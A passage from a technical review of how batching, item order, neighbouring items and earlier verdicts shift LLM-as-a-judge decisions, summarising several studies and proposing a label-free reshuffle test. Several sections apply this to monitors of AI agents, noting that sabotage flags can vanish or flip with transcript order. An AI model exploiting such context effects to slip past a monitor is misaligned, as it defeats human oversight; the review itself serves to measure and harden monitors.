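Few validation exercises would detect a fall from 0.800 to 0.788. The measured changes were also small for the five smaller models on harm and grading, where batching changed AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010, although 11 to 22% of decisions changed from one random batch to another. Xie and Alanwar estimate that context contributed 6 to 24% of the variance in these cases. On star ratings, they estimate that it contributed less than 1%, but about 3 to 4% of decisions still changed.

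The model assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that context affects every item equally strongly. It predicted the share of items with mixed decisions across six batches to within 0.4 percentage points on average. Across fifteen batches the prediction was 1.8 points too low, which suggests that some items are more sensitive to their neighbours than others. The estimated share of variance also varies with the cut-off, by a factor of up to 2.8 on harm and 5.2 on stars. The square-root relation is therefore a good guide to why many decisions can flip with little change in accuracy, but a rougher guide to how many flips a particular judge will have. The formula for flips in terms of errors does not need these assumptions.

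### A test without labels

Nobody has to know the right answers to count flips. Xie and Alanwar recommend that anyone who batches should make the same comparisons as they did and report the results. An operator can do so as follows:

1. Draw a sample of items from the real workload, including borderline ones.
2. Judge every item alone.
3. Shuffle the items, divide them into batches of the size planned for use (one such division is a partition), and judge them. Then shuffle again from scratch and repeat.
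4. Judge the first set of batches three more times: once with no change, once with the items' labels renamed, and once with the instruction reworded.
5. Count the share of decisions that differ in each comparison.

The results for Qwen3-4B on 2,000 student answers, in batches of 25, show how to interpret the outcome. Xie and Alanwar use the unchanged repeat to check for rounding noise.

| Comparison | Decisions changed |
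|---|---|
| Same batches, run again | 0.8% |
| Same batches, labels renamed | 1.6% |
| Same batches, instruction reworded | 4.7% |
| First random batches against second | 12.9% |
| Alone against in a batch | 15.7% |

The main result is the fourth row minus the largest of the three rows above it, here 8.2 percentage points. Subtracting the largest baseline is cautious, because a reworded instruction may slightly change the task. Both partitions have the same batch size, so the difference must come from the neighbours, their order or the item's own slot.

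The last row is a separate check of whether batches reproduce single-item verdicts, and its result can differ from the main result. On harm, the small Gemma-4 changed 13.0% of its decisions between random batches but 19.7% between single comments and batches, because it was also more lenient in batches. An operator that uses scores as well as decisions should also count changed scores. On harm and grading, a new random batch changed the written level of 19 to 39% of items.

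For 2,000 items in batches of 25, the single-item verdicts in step 2 take 2,000 calls, while steps 3 and 4 together take 400. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.2-point difference ran from 6.7 to 9.7. A sample of 500 items would make it about twice as wide, which is still narrow enough to detect an effect of this size. The interval should come from resampling whole batches, because verdicts written in the same reply may be correlated. Hida and colleagues warn that treating them as independent may understate the uncertainty. They also advise repeating the check for every new review, with a first sample of studies screened one at a time, because the effect of batching varied so much between their five reviews.

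The operator should also decide in advance how large a difference it will tolerate. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none used a numerical margin set beforehand. But compression research does offer a good example of how to measure the baseline. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision model can become before its decisions change, reruns the uncompressed model under different processing conditions to count how many decisions flip without compression.

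The studies that found batching safe came close to running this test. Fagerberg and colleagues repeated every condition ten times but kept the references in the same order, so their repeats measure the models' random variation but not any effect of the neighbours. Reshuffling before each run would have captured both without adding runs, although separating them would still have required some repeats in the same order. Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and ran each condition once. Their whole experiment cost about $152, so they could have afforded a second shuffle.

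Although none of these studies judged agent transcripts, the test should suit a monitor of AI agents because it needs no labelled examples of sabotage, which are scarce. A monitor flags very few items, so the share of flags that survive a reshuffle is more useful than the flip rate. If a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts in two random partitions and flags 50 each time, with 30 flagged both times, the flip rate is only 0.4%, but 20 of the 50 flags from either partition disappear in the other.

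### Is the single-item verdict right?

The test uses the verdict on an item judged alone as its baseline, but that verdict can be worse than the batched one. In Fagerberg and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant references when it read them singly and 98% in batches of 200. GPT-5's rate was also lowest for single references, at 95%. This happened even though the researchers corrected their answer key in a way that favoured single-item verdicts. They reconsidered a human label only when all ten single-item runs of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted it.

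Other studies also include cases where models were more accurate in batches. In Pipal and colleagues' study, several models labelled the topic of tweets more accurately in larger batches. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) tested seven older models on six classification tasks. Average accuracy was 75.5% on single items and 72.3% in batches, but almost all of the models did better in batches on one task, deciding how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another.

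Xie and Alanwar compared each single-item decision with the majority decision from fifteen random batches, for five models on two tasks. Where the two differed, the majority decision matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten model-task combinations, and 83% of the time in one of those four. In the other six, the single-item decision did at least as well. Single-item decisions are also somewhat arbitrary, since rewording the instruction changed 3 to 8% of them.

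They then adjusted the cut-offs so that single and batched judging gave the same number of yes decisions. Single-item decisions differed from the majority decision of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, and decisions from one further batch differed from such a majority on 11.0%. By this measure, judging an item alone has about the same effect as judging it in another batch.

The decision a model makes when it judges an input alone is the natural reference, because no random draw of neighbours can affect it and because batching is supposed to reproduce it more cheaply. If the decision differs in a batch, batching has changed it, but only labels can show whether the change was an improvement. Even if batching improves decisions on average, the decision on a given input can still flip depending on which other inputs share its batch. When Gemma-4-31B rated comments for harm, its AUROC rose from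 0.837 for single comments to 0.869 in batches, largely because it spread its ratings over more levels and so produced fewer ties. Yet reshuffling the batches changed its decision on about one comment in twelve.

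## How do neighbouring items change a verdict?

Neighbouring items change a verdict through their texts and the verdicts the judge has already given them. When Xie and Alanwar edited the texts and the earlier verdicts separately, each kind of edit changed about 15 to 17% of decisions on average. The direction is less settled. Strong neighbours usually lower a middling item's score, but a low score left in view from an earlier evaluation also tends to lower the next one.

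### Editing a reply halfway through

A new batch normally changes both channels at once, because the new neighbours have different texts and receive different verdicts. Xie and Alanwar separated the channels by using the fact that a language model continues a text the same way whether or not it wrote that text. They let a judge begin its reply to a batch of 25 and cut the reply off just before the verdict on one target item. Then they altered part of the text and recalculated the probabilities of the possible verdicts on the target.

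They used 200 targets for each task and the same five small models as before. Each target appeared once in the middle of a batch and once at the end. A second batch, with the same target but 24 different neighbours, supplied the replacement material. In one edit, they replaced the verdicts before the target with those from the second batch and kept the neighbours' texts. In another, they replaced the texts and kept the verdicts. In a third, they replaced both. The instructions, the target's text, its slot and the layout of the reply stayed the same.

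A decision counted as changed if it differed from the result of the same calculation without an edit. The unedited calculation reproduced the judge's original verdict in 97.8 to 99.5% of cases, so the procedure itself changed few verdicts. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Edit | Harm: decisions changed | Grading: decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from the other batch | 11–23% | 7–21% |
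| Neighbours' texts from the other batch | 13–20% | 9–26% |
| Both from the other batch | 9–16% | 9–22% |
| Judge's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 8–18% | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by single-item verdicts | 5–12% | 2–8% |
| Earlier verdicts one level lower | 8–38% | 18–54% |
| Earlier verdicts one level higher | 5–18% | 5–33% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced by dashes | 12–41% | 12–26% |
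| Dashes, with verdicts from the other batch | 12–42% | 12–26% |

Across both tasks, replacing the verdicts changed 7 to 23% of decisions, replacing the texts changed 9 to 26%, and replacing both changed 9 to 22%.

The other edits give some idea of how the verdict channel works. Shuffling the earlier verdicts among the neighbours changed 5 to 19% of decisions, even though the number of verdicts at each level stayed the same. The judge is therefore not just responding to how many times it has said yes. Replacing the earlier verdicts with the ones the judge gave each neighbour when judging it alone changed 2 to 12%. Xie and Alanwar take this as a sign that some of the influence is indirect, with the batch altering the verdicts on the neighbours and those altered verdicts then affecting the target.

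The last two rows of the table show that, once dashes had replaced the neighbours' texts, bringing in another batch's verdicts moved the share of changed decisions by no more than two points for any model. A more extreme edit, setting every earlier verdict to the lowest level, changed 69% of Qwen3-8B's harm decisions when the texts were present, but only 10% when dashes had replaced them. Xie and Alanwar draw no conclusions from that edit, because a judge would not write such a reply itself. Still, the pattern suggests that the model uses each text and its verdict together as an example of how to apply the scale, which a verdict beside a dash cannot provide.

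### Why the two effects do not add up

GLM-4-9B changed 21% of its grading decisions when Xie and Alanwar replaced the verdicts, 26% when they replaced the texts, and 14% when they replaced both. In all ten combinations of model and task, replacing both changed fewer decisions than the two single replacements did in total. In seven, it changed fewer than either single replacement.

Counts of decisions are a poor guide to whether effects add up, since two pushes can cancel and a decision can change only once. Xie and Alanwar therefore also compared probabilities. Let P(T, V) be the probability of a yes when the texts come from batch T and the verdicts from batch V. If the original batch is A and the other is B, the part of the double replacement that the single ones do not explain is

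J = P(B, B) − P(B, A) − P(A, B) + P(A, A).

If the two channels made separate contributions, J would be zero. The following made-up probabilities show how far from zero it can be.

| | Verdicts from A | Verdicts from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Texts from A** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Texts from B** | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each single replacement lowers the probability by 0.4, so adding the two effects predicts 0.1 for the double replacement. The actual value is 0.9, and J is 0.8.

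In nine of the ten combinations, the average square of J was about twice the average square of the change from a single replacement. Four unrelated situations would give about this ratio, because J combines four values and a single change combines two. Replacing just the texts or just the verdicts therefore affected the judge almost as much as giving it a completely new batch.

The made-up example can't be explained by probabilities being squeezed near 0 and 1. Squeezing can stop effects that add up on some hidden scale from adding up as probabilities, but new texts would still push the target in the same direction whichever verdicts accompanied them. In the example, they push it down when the verdicts come from A and up when they come from B. Xie and Alanwar found this kind of crossing, with a gap of more than 0.2, in 349 of 3,991 cases. They estimate that numerical noise could explain about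 60 of these, or 115 at most.

In 95% of the crossings, mismatched pairs of texts and verdicts gave probabilities closer to 0.5 than matched pairs did. A judge is evidently less certain when the verdicts it sees do not fit the texts. The influence therefore cannot be divided into a share from texts and a share from verdicts. Replacing only the texts or only the verdicts may also exaggerate the effect each has in ordinary use, since a judge normally sees texts alongside its own verdicts on them.

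### Two possible directions

A verdict can move towards the character of the earlier items, which is called assimilation, or away from it, which is called contrast. The teacher who marks down an ordinary essay after reading a brilliant one shows contrast. The shares in the table of edits do not distinguish between the two.

Xie and Alanwar cite two precedents for contrast in people. Parducci (1965) proposed that people rate an item relative to the range of items they see. For example, if the essays so far deserve between two and six marks out of ten, a six looks excellent, but it looks average once some tens arrive. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that after making one decision, they become more likely to make the opposite one next. The first effect comes from the items, as in the text channel, and the second comes from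 earlier decisions, as in the verdict channel. A language model could also show the reverse of contrast in either channel, by judging an item to be more like its neighbours or by repeating its earlier verdicts.

### Strong openings and weak openings

An early test in language models found mostly contrast, meaning that an item scores higher after weak items and lower after strong ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked four models to score how well passages answered a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the exact answer). They were looking for threshold priming, in which the first items a judge sees set the standard for the rest. Scholer and colleagues (2013) had found it in people, who rated documents higher after starting with irrelevant ones.

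Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of ten queries. In every trial, they picked four or eight passages with a reference score of 2 and put all of them in each of two batches. One batch opened with passages that had a reference score of 3, and the other with passages that had a reference score of 0. Any difference in the shared passages' scores therefore came from the opening. The table gives the shared passages' average score over the ten queries.

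| Judge | Four opening passages, then four: after strong / after weak | Eight opening passages, then eight: after strong / after weak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 / 1.86 | 1.30 / 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 / 1.67 | 1.29 / 2.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 / 2.07 | 1.97 / 2.10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65 / 2.04 | 1.75 / 1.70 |

For GPT-4o, the opening passages moved the average score by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a four-level scale. On the query "how long is life cycle of flea", the same passages averaged 0.88 after a strong opening and 1.74 after a weak one. On a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, however, GPT-4o gave slightly higher scores after strong openings in the two shorter arrangements. Llama-2-70B showed contrast when four passages followed an opening of four, no significant difference when eight followed four, and slight assimilation when eight followed eight. Chen and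 colleagues suggest that a high first score may sometimes anchor later ones, but they did not test this. All four models studied are now old.

No passage was scored alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether strong openings lowered the scores or weak ones raised them. In most cases the averages after weak openings were closer to the reference score of 2, so the strong openings may have distorted the scores more. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of reading strong passages from the effect of having scored them highly, because a judge would normally have done both before it reached the other passages.

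The shifts that Hida and colleagues measured in literature screening also look like contrast. Llama-3.3-70B became more willing to include studies when most of them were irrelevant, and stricter in the one review where half were relevant.

### A history of yes or no

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect the next one, using 84,088 calls to 12 models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was a healthy choice.

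Each model judged every test item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. Temkit wrote these histories in advance, with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The answers were correct, so a history of mostly "no" answers also contained mostly bad code, nasty comments or unhealthy meals. Every condition ran ten times.

The most common of the ten answers differed from the fresh one in 15.3% of cases. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of the difference is random variation, although repeated runs on a fresh item agreed about 97% of the time.

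The published numbers do not support the direction Temkit gives for the overall effect, which it describes as a shift of about five percentage points towards "no". The bias score is the change in the probability of "no" after mostly negative or balanced histories, but of "yes" after mostly positive ones. A negative score for "no" therefore means that the model became more likely to answer "yes".

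| Earlier answers | Published bias score | Answer it refers to | Implied change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "no" | +11 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | "no" | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" | +5 points |

The five-point figure averages these three scores, so it mixes changes in "no" with changes in "yes". By the paper's definition, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, by about nine points on average.

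Two other results in the paper fit this reading. Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly on the code questions. In a fresh conversation it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and for both models it rose after negative histories as well as positive ones. Temkit also lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in all ten fresh runs, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard." After ten mostly negative turns, the model called all five appropriate every time.

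The findings about the effect's size do not depend on its sign. Negative histories moved answers about 1.5 times as far as positive ones, and balanced histories moved them almost as far as negative ones. On average, the shift was no larger after 50 turns than after five, although Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" on code kept rising. The shift was roughly twice as strong, in standardised terms, on items where a model's fresh answers were most divided.

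Balanced histories also shift verdicts, which suggests that much of the shift comes from having any earlier judgements in the conversation. On code, 50 balanced turns moved GPT-4.1 Nano by 30 points and Llama 3.2 3B by 45. When Temkit replaced those turns with trivia, such as the capital of France, the shifts fell to 5 and 18 points. Balanced turns may also explain another of Temkit's results, that five mostly negative turns had the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread through it. Temkit concludes that any five turns are enough, but the other 45 were balanced, and balanced turns alone moved these two models about as far.

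A possible reason is that the models were too strict without examples. GPT-4.1 Nano's average probability of "yes" was only 0.13 on 21 pieces of code, seven of which Temkit had written to be clearly good. Examples of any kind may have given it a more realistic standard, and it had little room to become stricter.

Temkit reports assimilation when the main answer in the history was also the right answer for the test item, and contrast when it was not. A general shift towards "yes" could produce both patterns. Temkit coded ambiguous items as "yes", so "yes" was the right answer for two-thirds of the items. More "yes" answers to these items would count as assimilation after a positive history and as contrast after a negative one.

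The evidence has other weaknesses. Each question had only 21 test items, and on comments the effect is no longer clearly different from zero once the analysis allows for the choice of items. Temkit's program could not extract a yes or no from 7.1% of the replies, mostly from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. The reported standardised effect is −0.17, but it could lie anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32 depending on what those replies would have been. Qwen3 4B had a significant average score of the opposite sign, and so did Qwen3 30B under some ways of removing duplicated data. Temkit calls this resistance to the history, but that label depends on the same reading of the sign.

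### Earlier scores left in view

A judge can also see a score without seeing the item that received it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a model revises an answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt includes the previous score. The concern about anchoring comes from an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the UN. The average guess was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65.

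Eight models scored the same 20 texts under different prompts, from 0 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. Another added that the answer was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when shown the earlier score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Scores also fell for 50 of the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 without the earlier score, so the result is not entirely due to scores close to 5 having more room to fall than to rise.

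A low earlier score can lower the next score, which looks like assimilation, but how low the earlier score was did not always matter. On one creative-writing task, the probability that GPT-4.1's score would begin with a 5 was 0.93 when it saw no earlier score. When it saw an earlier score, whether 1.0 or 3.9, its own score almost always began with a 4 and averaged 4.36. If the earlier score had acted as an anchor, 1.0 should have lowered GPT-4.1's score more than 3.9 did. GPT-4.1 behaved more as if it had learned that someone had already rejected the text. On a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as expected from anchoring.

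Kapetanovic and colleagues found clearer assimilation with labels than with scores. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three compliance categories, with and without a wrong label from an earlier evaluation in the prompt. Its accuracy was 76% without the wrong label and 68% with it. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly without the wrong label, 17 changed to that label when the prompt included it. GPT-4.1 also judged another 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 22% of them when it could not see the old label and 11% when it could.

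This is only indirect evidence about neighbours, because the earlier score or label described the same item or a previous version of it, so a judge might reasonably have considered that information relevant. The earlier numerical scores were all below the pass mark, so the experiment does not show whether a high score would raise the next one. The prompt with the score also contained an attempt number, which may have had its own effect.

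Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They added a reference answer to the prompt, labelled with the score it deserved. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give a similar score to the answer they were judging. The researchers began the work after noticing that a single scored example in a prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers from a financial assistant.

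### What could explain the disagreement?

The studies differ in what the earlier material was, and in what they compared it with.

| Study | Earlier material | Comparison | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Strong or weak passages, with the judge's own scores | Strong against weak | Contrast, with exceptions |
| Temkit | Good or bad items, with prepared answers | Any history against none | Towards "yes" after every history |
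| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A low score or wrong label for the same item | Earlier verdict against none | Assimilation |
| Li and colleagues | An answer to the same question, with its score | Scored reference against none | Assimilation |

The choice of comparison matters because earlier material of any kind may shift every verdict. Chen and colleagues compared two openings, which would cancel out any shift common to both. Temkit compared histories with an empty conversation, so the common shift dominates the result. If the bias scores mean what their definition implies, the two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Models showed a contrast effect, saying "yes" about six points more often after mostly negative histories than after mostly positive ones.

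The other likely reason is that a neighbour and an earlier verdict give the judge different information. A strong neighbour shows the judge what a high-scoring item looks like, so a middling item looks worse by comparison. An earlier verdict on the same item is more like a colleague's opinion of it, which the judge may adopt. The studies that found assimilation mostly used earlier verdicts, or something close to them.

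In a real batch, the texts of strong neighbours might lower the next score while their high scores raise it, and the balance could vary with the model and the number of neighbours. That might explain why Llama-2-70B changed direction in longer batches. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Temkit cannot test this, because their bad items came with low scores or negative answers. Xie and Alanwar's edits, which raise or lower the verdicts while keeping the texts, could test it if the analysis records which way each decision moves.

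The direction of the effect would determine which mistake a monitor of AI agents makes. After several blatant cases of sabotage, a mildly suspicious transcript would look harmless under contrast and more suspicious under assimilation. None of these experiments used agent transcripts, and the results vary too much between models and designs to predict which mistake a given monitor would make.

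## How much depends on position?

Shuffling the same 25 items within a prompt changes almost as many decisions as putting each item in a completely new batch. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, most of this effect came from the order of an item's neighbours. The item's own slot and the choice of neighbours each contributed much less. Position can also affect a judge that compares just two answers, although swapping the answers hardly changes the judgments of several models from 2026.

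### Changing one thing at a time

A new random batch changes the membership of an item's batch, the order of its neighbours and its own slot all at once. To separate these factors, Xie and Alanwar started from one random division of the items into batches and built variants that each changed some factors and kept the others. The last column below averages the results for their five smaller models on harm and grading.

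| Change to the batch | Order of neighbours | Slot | Membership | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item stays put and its neighbours move | New | Same | Same | 10.8% |
| The whole batch is in a new order | New | New | Same | 13.6% |
| The item stays put and gets new neighbours | New | Same | New | 13.1% |
| New random batch | New | New | New | 14.8% |

Changing an input's neighbours also changes their order, so the effect of membership has to be calculated by subtraction. The second and fourth rows differ only in whether membership changes, which adds 1.2 percentage points to the flip rate. The third and fourth differ only in whether the slot changes, which adds 1.7 points. Order alone accounts for 10.8 points. The remaining 1.1 points are an interaction, meaning that the effect of a slot depends on which neighbours are in the batch. Subtraction is valid because half of each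 flip rate equals the variance in decisions that the changed factors cause, and the three factors are independent when inputs are divided into batches at random.

Order therefore causes about 73% of the flips. That figure overstates its influence on the judge's underlying scores, because the number of flips grows with the square root of the variance. A factor that alone causes 73% of the flips contributes about 0.73², or 53%, of the variance. Xie and Alanwar used their threshold model to estimate each factor's share of the variance that context adds to the scores. The ranges cover the ten combinations of model and task.

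| Source | Share of the variance from context |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 0.42–0.69 |
| Slot | 0.09–0.32 |
| Membership | 0.01–0.25 |
| Interaction of slot and membership | −0.07–0.18 |

A true share cannot be negative, so the −0.07 reflects sampling error. The estimates for membership are imprecise because each is a small difference between two much larger numbers. In later runs, Xie and Alanwar had the judges grade every batch from two random divisions in nine orders, which averages out much of the effect of order and slot. Membership's estimated share in these runs was 0.11 to 0.22, and it was clearly above zero in all ten combinations.

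The large share for order still reflects influence from the other items, because rearranging the thirteenth item's neighbours changes which texts and verdicts come before it. An operator who always kept the same 25 items together but let their order vary would avoid less than a tenth of the flips. Fixing the order as well would make the verdicts repeatable, but they would still depend on the order the operator chose. If a monitor that reads several agent transcripts in one prompt behaved like these judges of short texts, an alert about one session could depend on the order in which the sessions arrived.

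### The first slot

To measure the effect of order alone, Xie and Alanwar kept the items in the first, seventh, 13th, 19th and 25th slots in place and shuffled the rest. Only 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 9.9 to 11.8% in the other four. This is probably because the judge writes its first verdict before any other, so only the texts of the other items can influence it.

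A more stable verdict may still differ from the one the judge would give elsewhere in the batch. When Xie and Alanwar edited replies so that the judge answered first about an item from the middle or end of the batch, 6 to 22% of decisions changed.

The stability of the first slot also distorted the original measure of membership. The plan before the runs was to compare items that stayed put and got new neighbours with items that stayed put while their old neighbours changed places. The second group came from the five fixed slots, so the first slot made up a fifth of the data, although it holds only one item in 25 in a real batch. This lowered the measured effect of order from 10.8% to 9.6%. Subtracting 9.6 instead of 10.8 from 13.1 gives 3.5 points instead of 2.3, which overstates the effect of new neighbours by about half.

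On the scale of the underlying scores, the original measure gave membership a share of 0.22 to 0.44. Weighting the slots correctly reduced this to 0.10 to 0.30, which still includes the interaction with slot. When the whole batch was shuffled, about one item in 25 landed in its old slot by chance. Of the decisions on those items, 11.0% changed, which is close to the weighted 10.8% and gives the weighting some independent support.

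The correction also affected a test that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance, which required at least three models to have a share clearly above zero on both tasks. All five models passed under the original measure, but only one passed after the reweighting. Adding the other items that had kept their slots raised the number to three, so they call the result borderline. The nine-order runs are better evidence that membership matters.

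### Reordering search results

Frohmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that grade search results. For each query, a search engine supplied 100 documents, which the model graded for relevance from 0 to 3 in five prompts of 20. Instead of having the open models write their grades, the researchers put a placeholder grade of 0 beside every document and read off the probability of each possible grade. The earlier grades in the prompt were therefore all identical, so order can affect a score even when earlier grades carry no information.

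The five trained scorers, all versions of Qwen3-4B, differed in ranking quality by at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their selections overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 when the order of the documents changed. Without this training, Qwen3-4B's selections overlapped by 0.44. GPT-5.4 ranked documents better than any of the trained scorers, but its selections overlapped by only 0.71, compared with 0.84 for the most consistent trained scorer. Some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency is noise, since it repeated only 96% of its grades when a small sample of prompts was rerun unchanged.

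The instability can carry over into training data. Developers often have a model score several answers to a question, then train another model to prefer the best answer to the worst. When the untrained Qwen3-4B saw the answers in ten random orders, it chose a correct answer in some orders and an incorrect one in others on 65.4% of questions. Its choice of best and worst answer changed between two orders 88% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice changed 49% of the time, or 85% if ties went to whichever answer came first. Ties matter because GPT-5.4 gave equal scores to nearly half of the pairs of answers.

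Frohmann and colleagues also found that a document's slot, together with which of the five prompts it was in, explained less than a fifth of the variation in its score. They attribute most of the rest to the accompanying documents, although other interactions may contribute. This agrees with Xie and Alanwar, who found that everything other than slot accounts for 68% to 91% of the variance.

Early documents scored somewhat higher on average, but part of that difference depended on the choice of placeholder. When the researchers forced documents into particular positions, they found no steady advantage in ranking quality for early positions and no dip in the middle on any of 18 collections. Models can still miss things in the middle of much longer inputs, such as agent transcripts.

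Removing one random document from the pool of 100 and adding the next search result at the end changed the untrained Qwen3-4B's top ten on 75% of queries, though average ranking quality moved by only 0.001.

Qwen3-4B ranked documents less well when it received them in the search engine's order, with the strongest first, than in a random order. Its ranking quality was 0.370 in the sorted order and 0.415 in the random one. Sorting puts strong documents together in one prompt and weak ones together in another, and a grade of 2 among strong documents does not mean the same as a 2 among weak ones. Assigning the sorted documents to the five prompts in turn, one at a time, raised the quality to 0.422 but did not make the selections measurably more stable.

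### Swapping two answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour one of two answers because of where it appears. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this bias by swapping the order of the answers. All three showed strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. Shi and colleagues (2025) later studied many judges and, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), found the bias strongest when the two answers were close in quality.

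The bias was still common in models from 2024 and 2025. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a bias or inconsistency. Haiku chose whichever summary came second for 794 of them, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and its preference for the second summary was much weaker.

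*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the favoured position depends on the layout of the prompt. Four judges compared pairs of summaries of the same news article, which were about the same length, and could not declare a tie. Swapping the order of the summaries changed which one the judge preferred on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent judge, and on up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

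DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to favour the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, cases in which it picked the first summary both times were 52 times as common as cases in which it picked the second both times. When the article came after the summaries, picking the second both times was 3.6 times as common. The summary next to the article was favoured in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout.

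Zarei and colleagues think that judges fall back on position when they can barely tell the summaries apart. Their data only partly support this, because the pairs with reversed preferences were hardly more similar than the others. They say that nearly all the pairs were similar, so similarity could not distinguish the two groups well.

Position affects the newest models much less on ordinary pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when a judge saw the same prompt again. Beyond this noise, the swap changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most six for each of five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These pairs often differed clearly in quality, so the result does not show that the same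 models would be as steady on Zarei and colleagues' nearly identical summaries.

Position bias may return with cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are classifiers like Jev that return probabilities instead of text. All eight showed position bias despite a prompt to ignore the order, with up to 24 extra changes per 100. Two of them are based on Qwen3.8-27B, which was among the five steady judges when it wrote out its verdicts. The experiment does not show whether the extra training, the request format or the missing explanation causes the difference.

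Position also affects human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested human judges in debates, a proposed oversight method in which two sides argue and a judge decides who is right. The judges were correct 63% of the time when the side that was right spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

If a judge does well on swapped pairs, that is only weak evidence that it will do well on batches. Swapping mainly tests whether the judge prefers a particular position, but most of the instability in Xie and Alanwar's batches came from how the neighbouring items were arranged. A judge that gives one verdict on two answers also has no earlier verdicts to influence it.

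### Why the place of earlier turns seemed not to matter

Temkit found that five mostly negative turns had about the same effect whether they were at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread through it. Xie and Alanwar found that order had a large effect in their batches, but the two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Temkit measured an average shift across 21 test items, while Xie and Alanwar counted individual decisions that changed in either direction. Random reordering doesn't systematically push verdicts towards yes or no, so the changes it causes can cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Temkit's result therefore doesn't rule out that many individual verdicts depend on the order of earlier turns.

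Temkit's design also left less for position to change. The test item always came last, and the answers to the earlier questions were fixed in advance. In a batch, a new order can change the verdicts on the neighbouring items, which then influence the verdict on the test item. Balanced turns filled the rest of each conversation. These shifted verdicts about as far by themselves, and may also have masked any effect of placement.

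A further experiment by Temkit does not establish how much position matters. Three models judged all 21 items in one conversation, starting with the clearly good ones and ending with the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the 14th position. Temkit interprets this as drift caused by the judge's own earlier answers, but an unbiased judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. When good and bad items alternated, the trend disappeared, as it would for an unbiased judge.

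In both studies, the measured effects were about as large after a few earlier items as after many. In Xie and Alanwar's study, decisions in the seventh slot, after six earlier verdicts, were about as sensitive to reordering as decisions in the 25th, after 24. Temkit found that five earlier turns shifted verdicts about as much as 50 did, on average. To test directly whether order matters in conversations, researchers could shuffle the same earlier turns several times, keep the final item fixed, and count how many more individual verdicts change than when they rerun the same order.

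## What happens when the items are agent transcripts?

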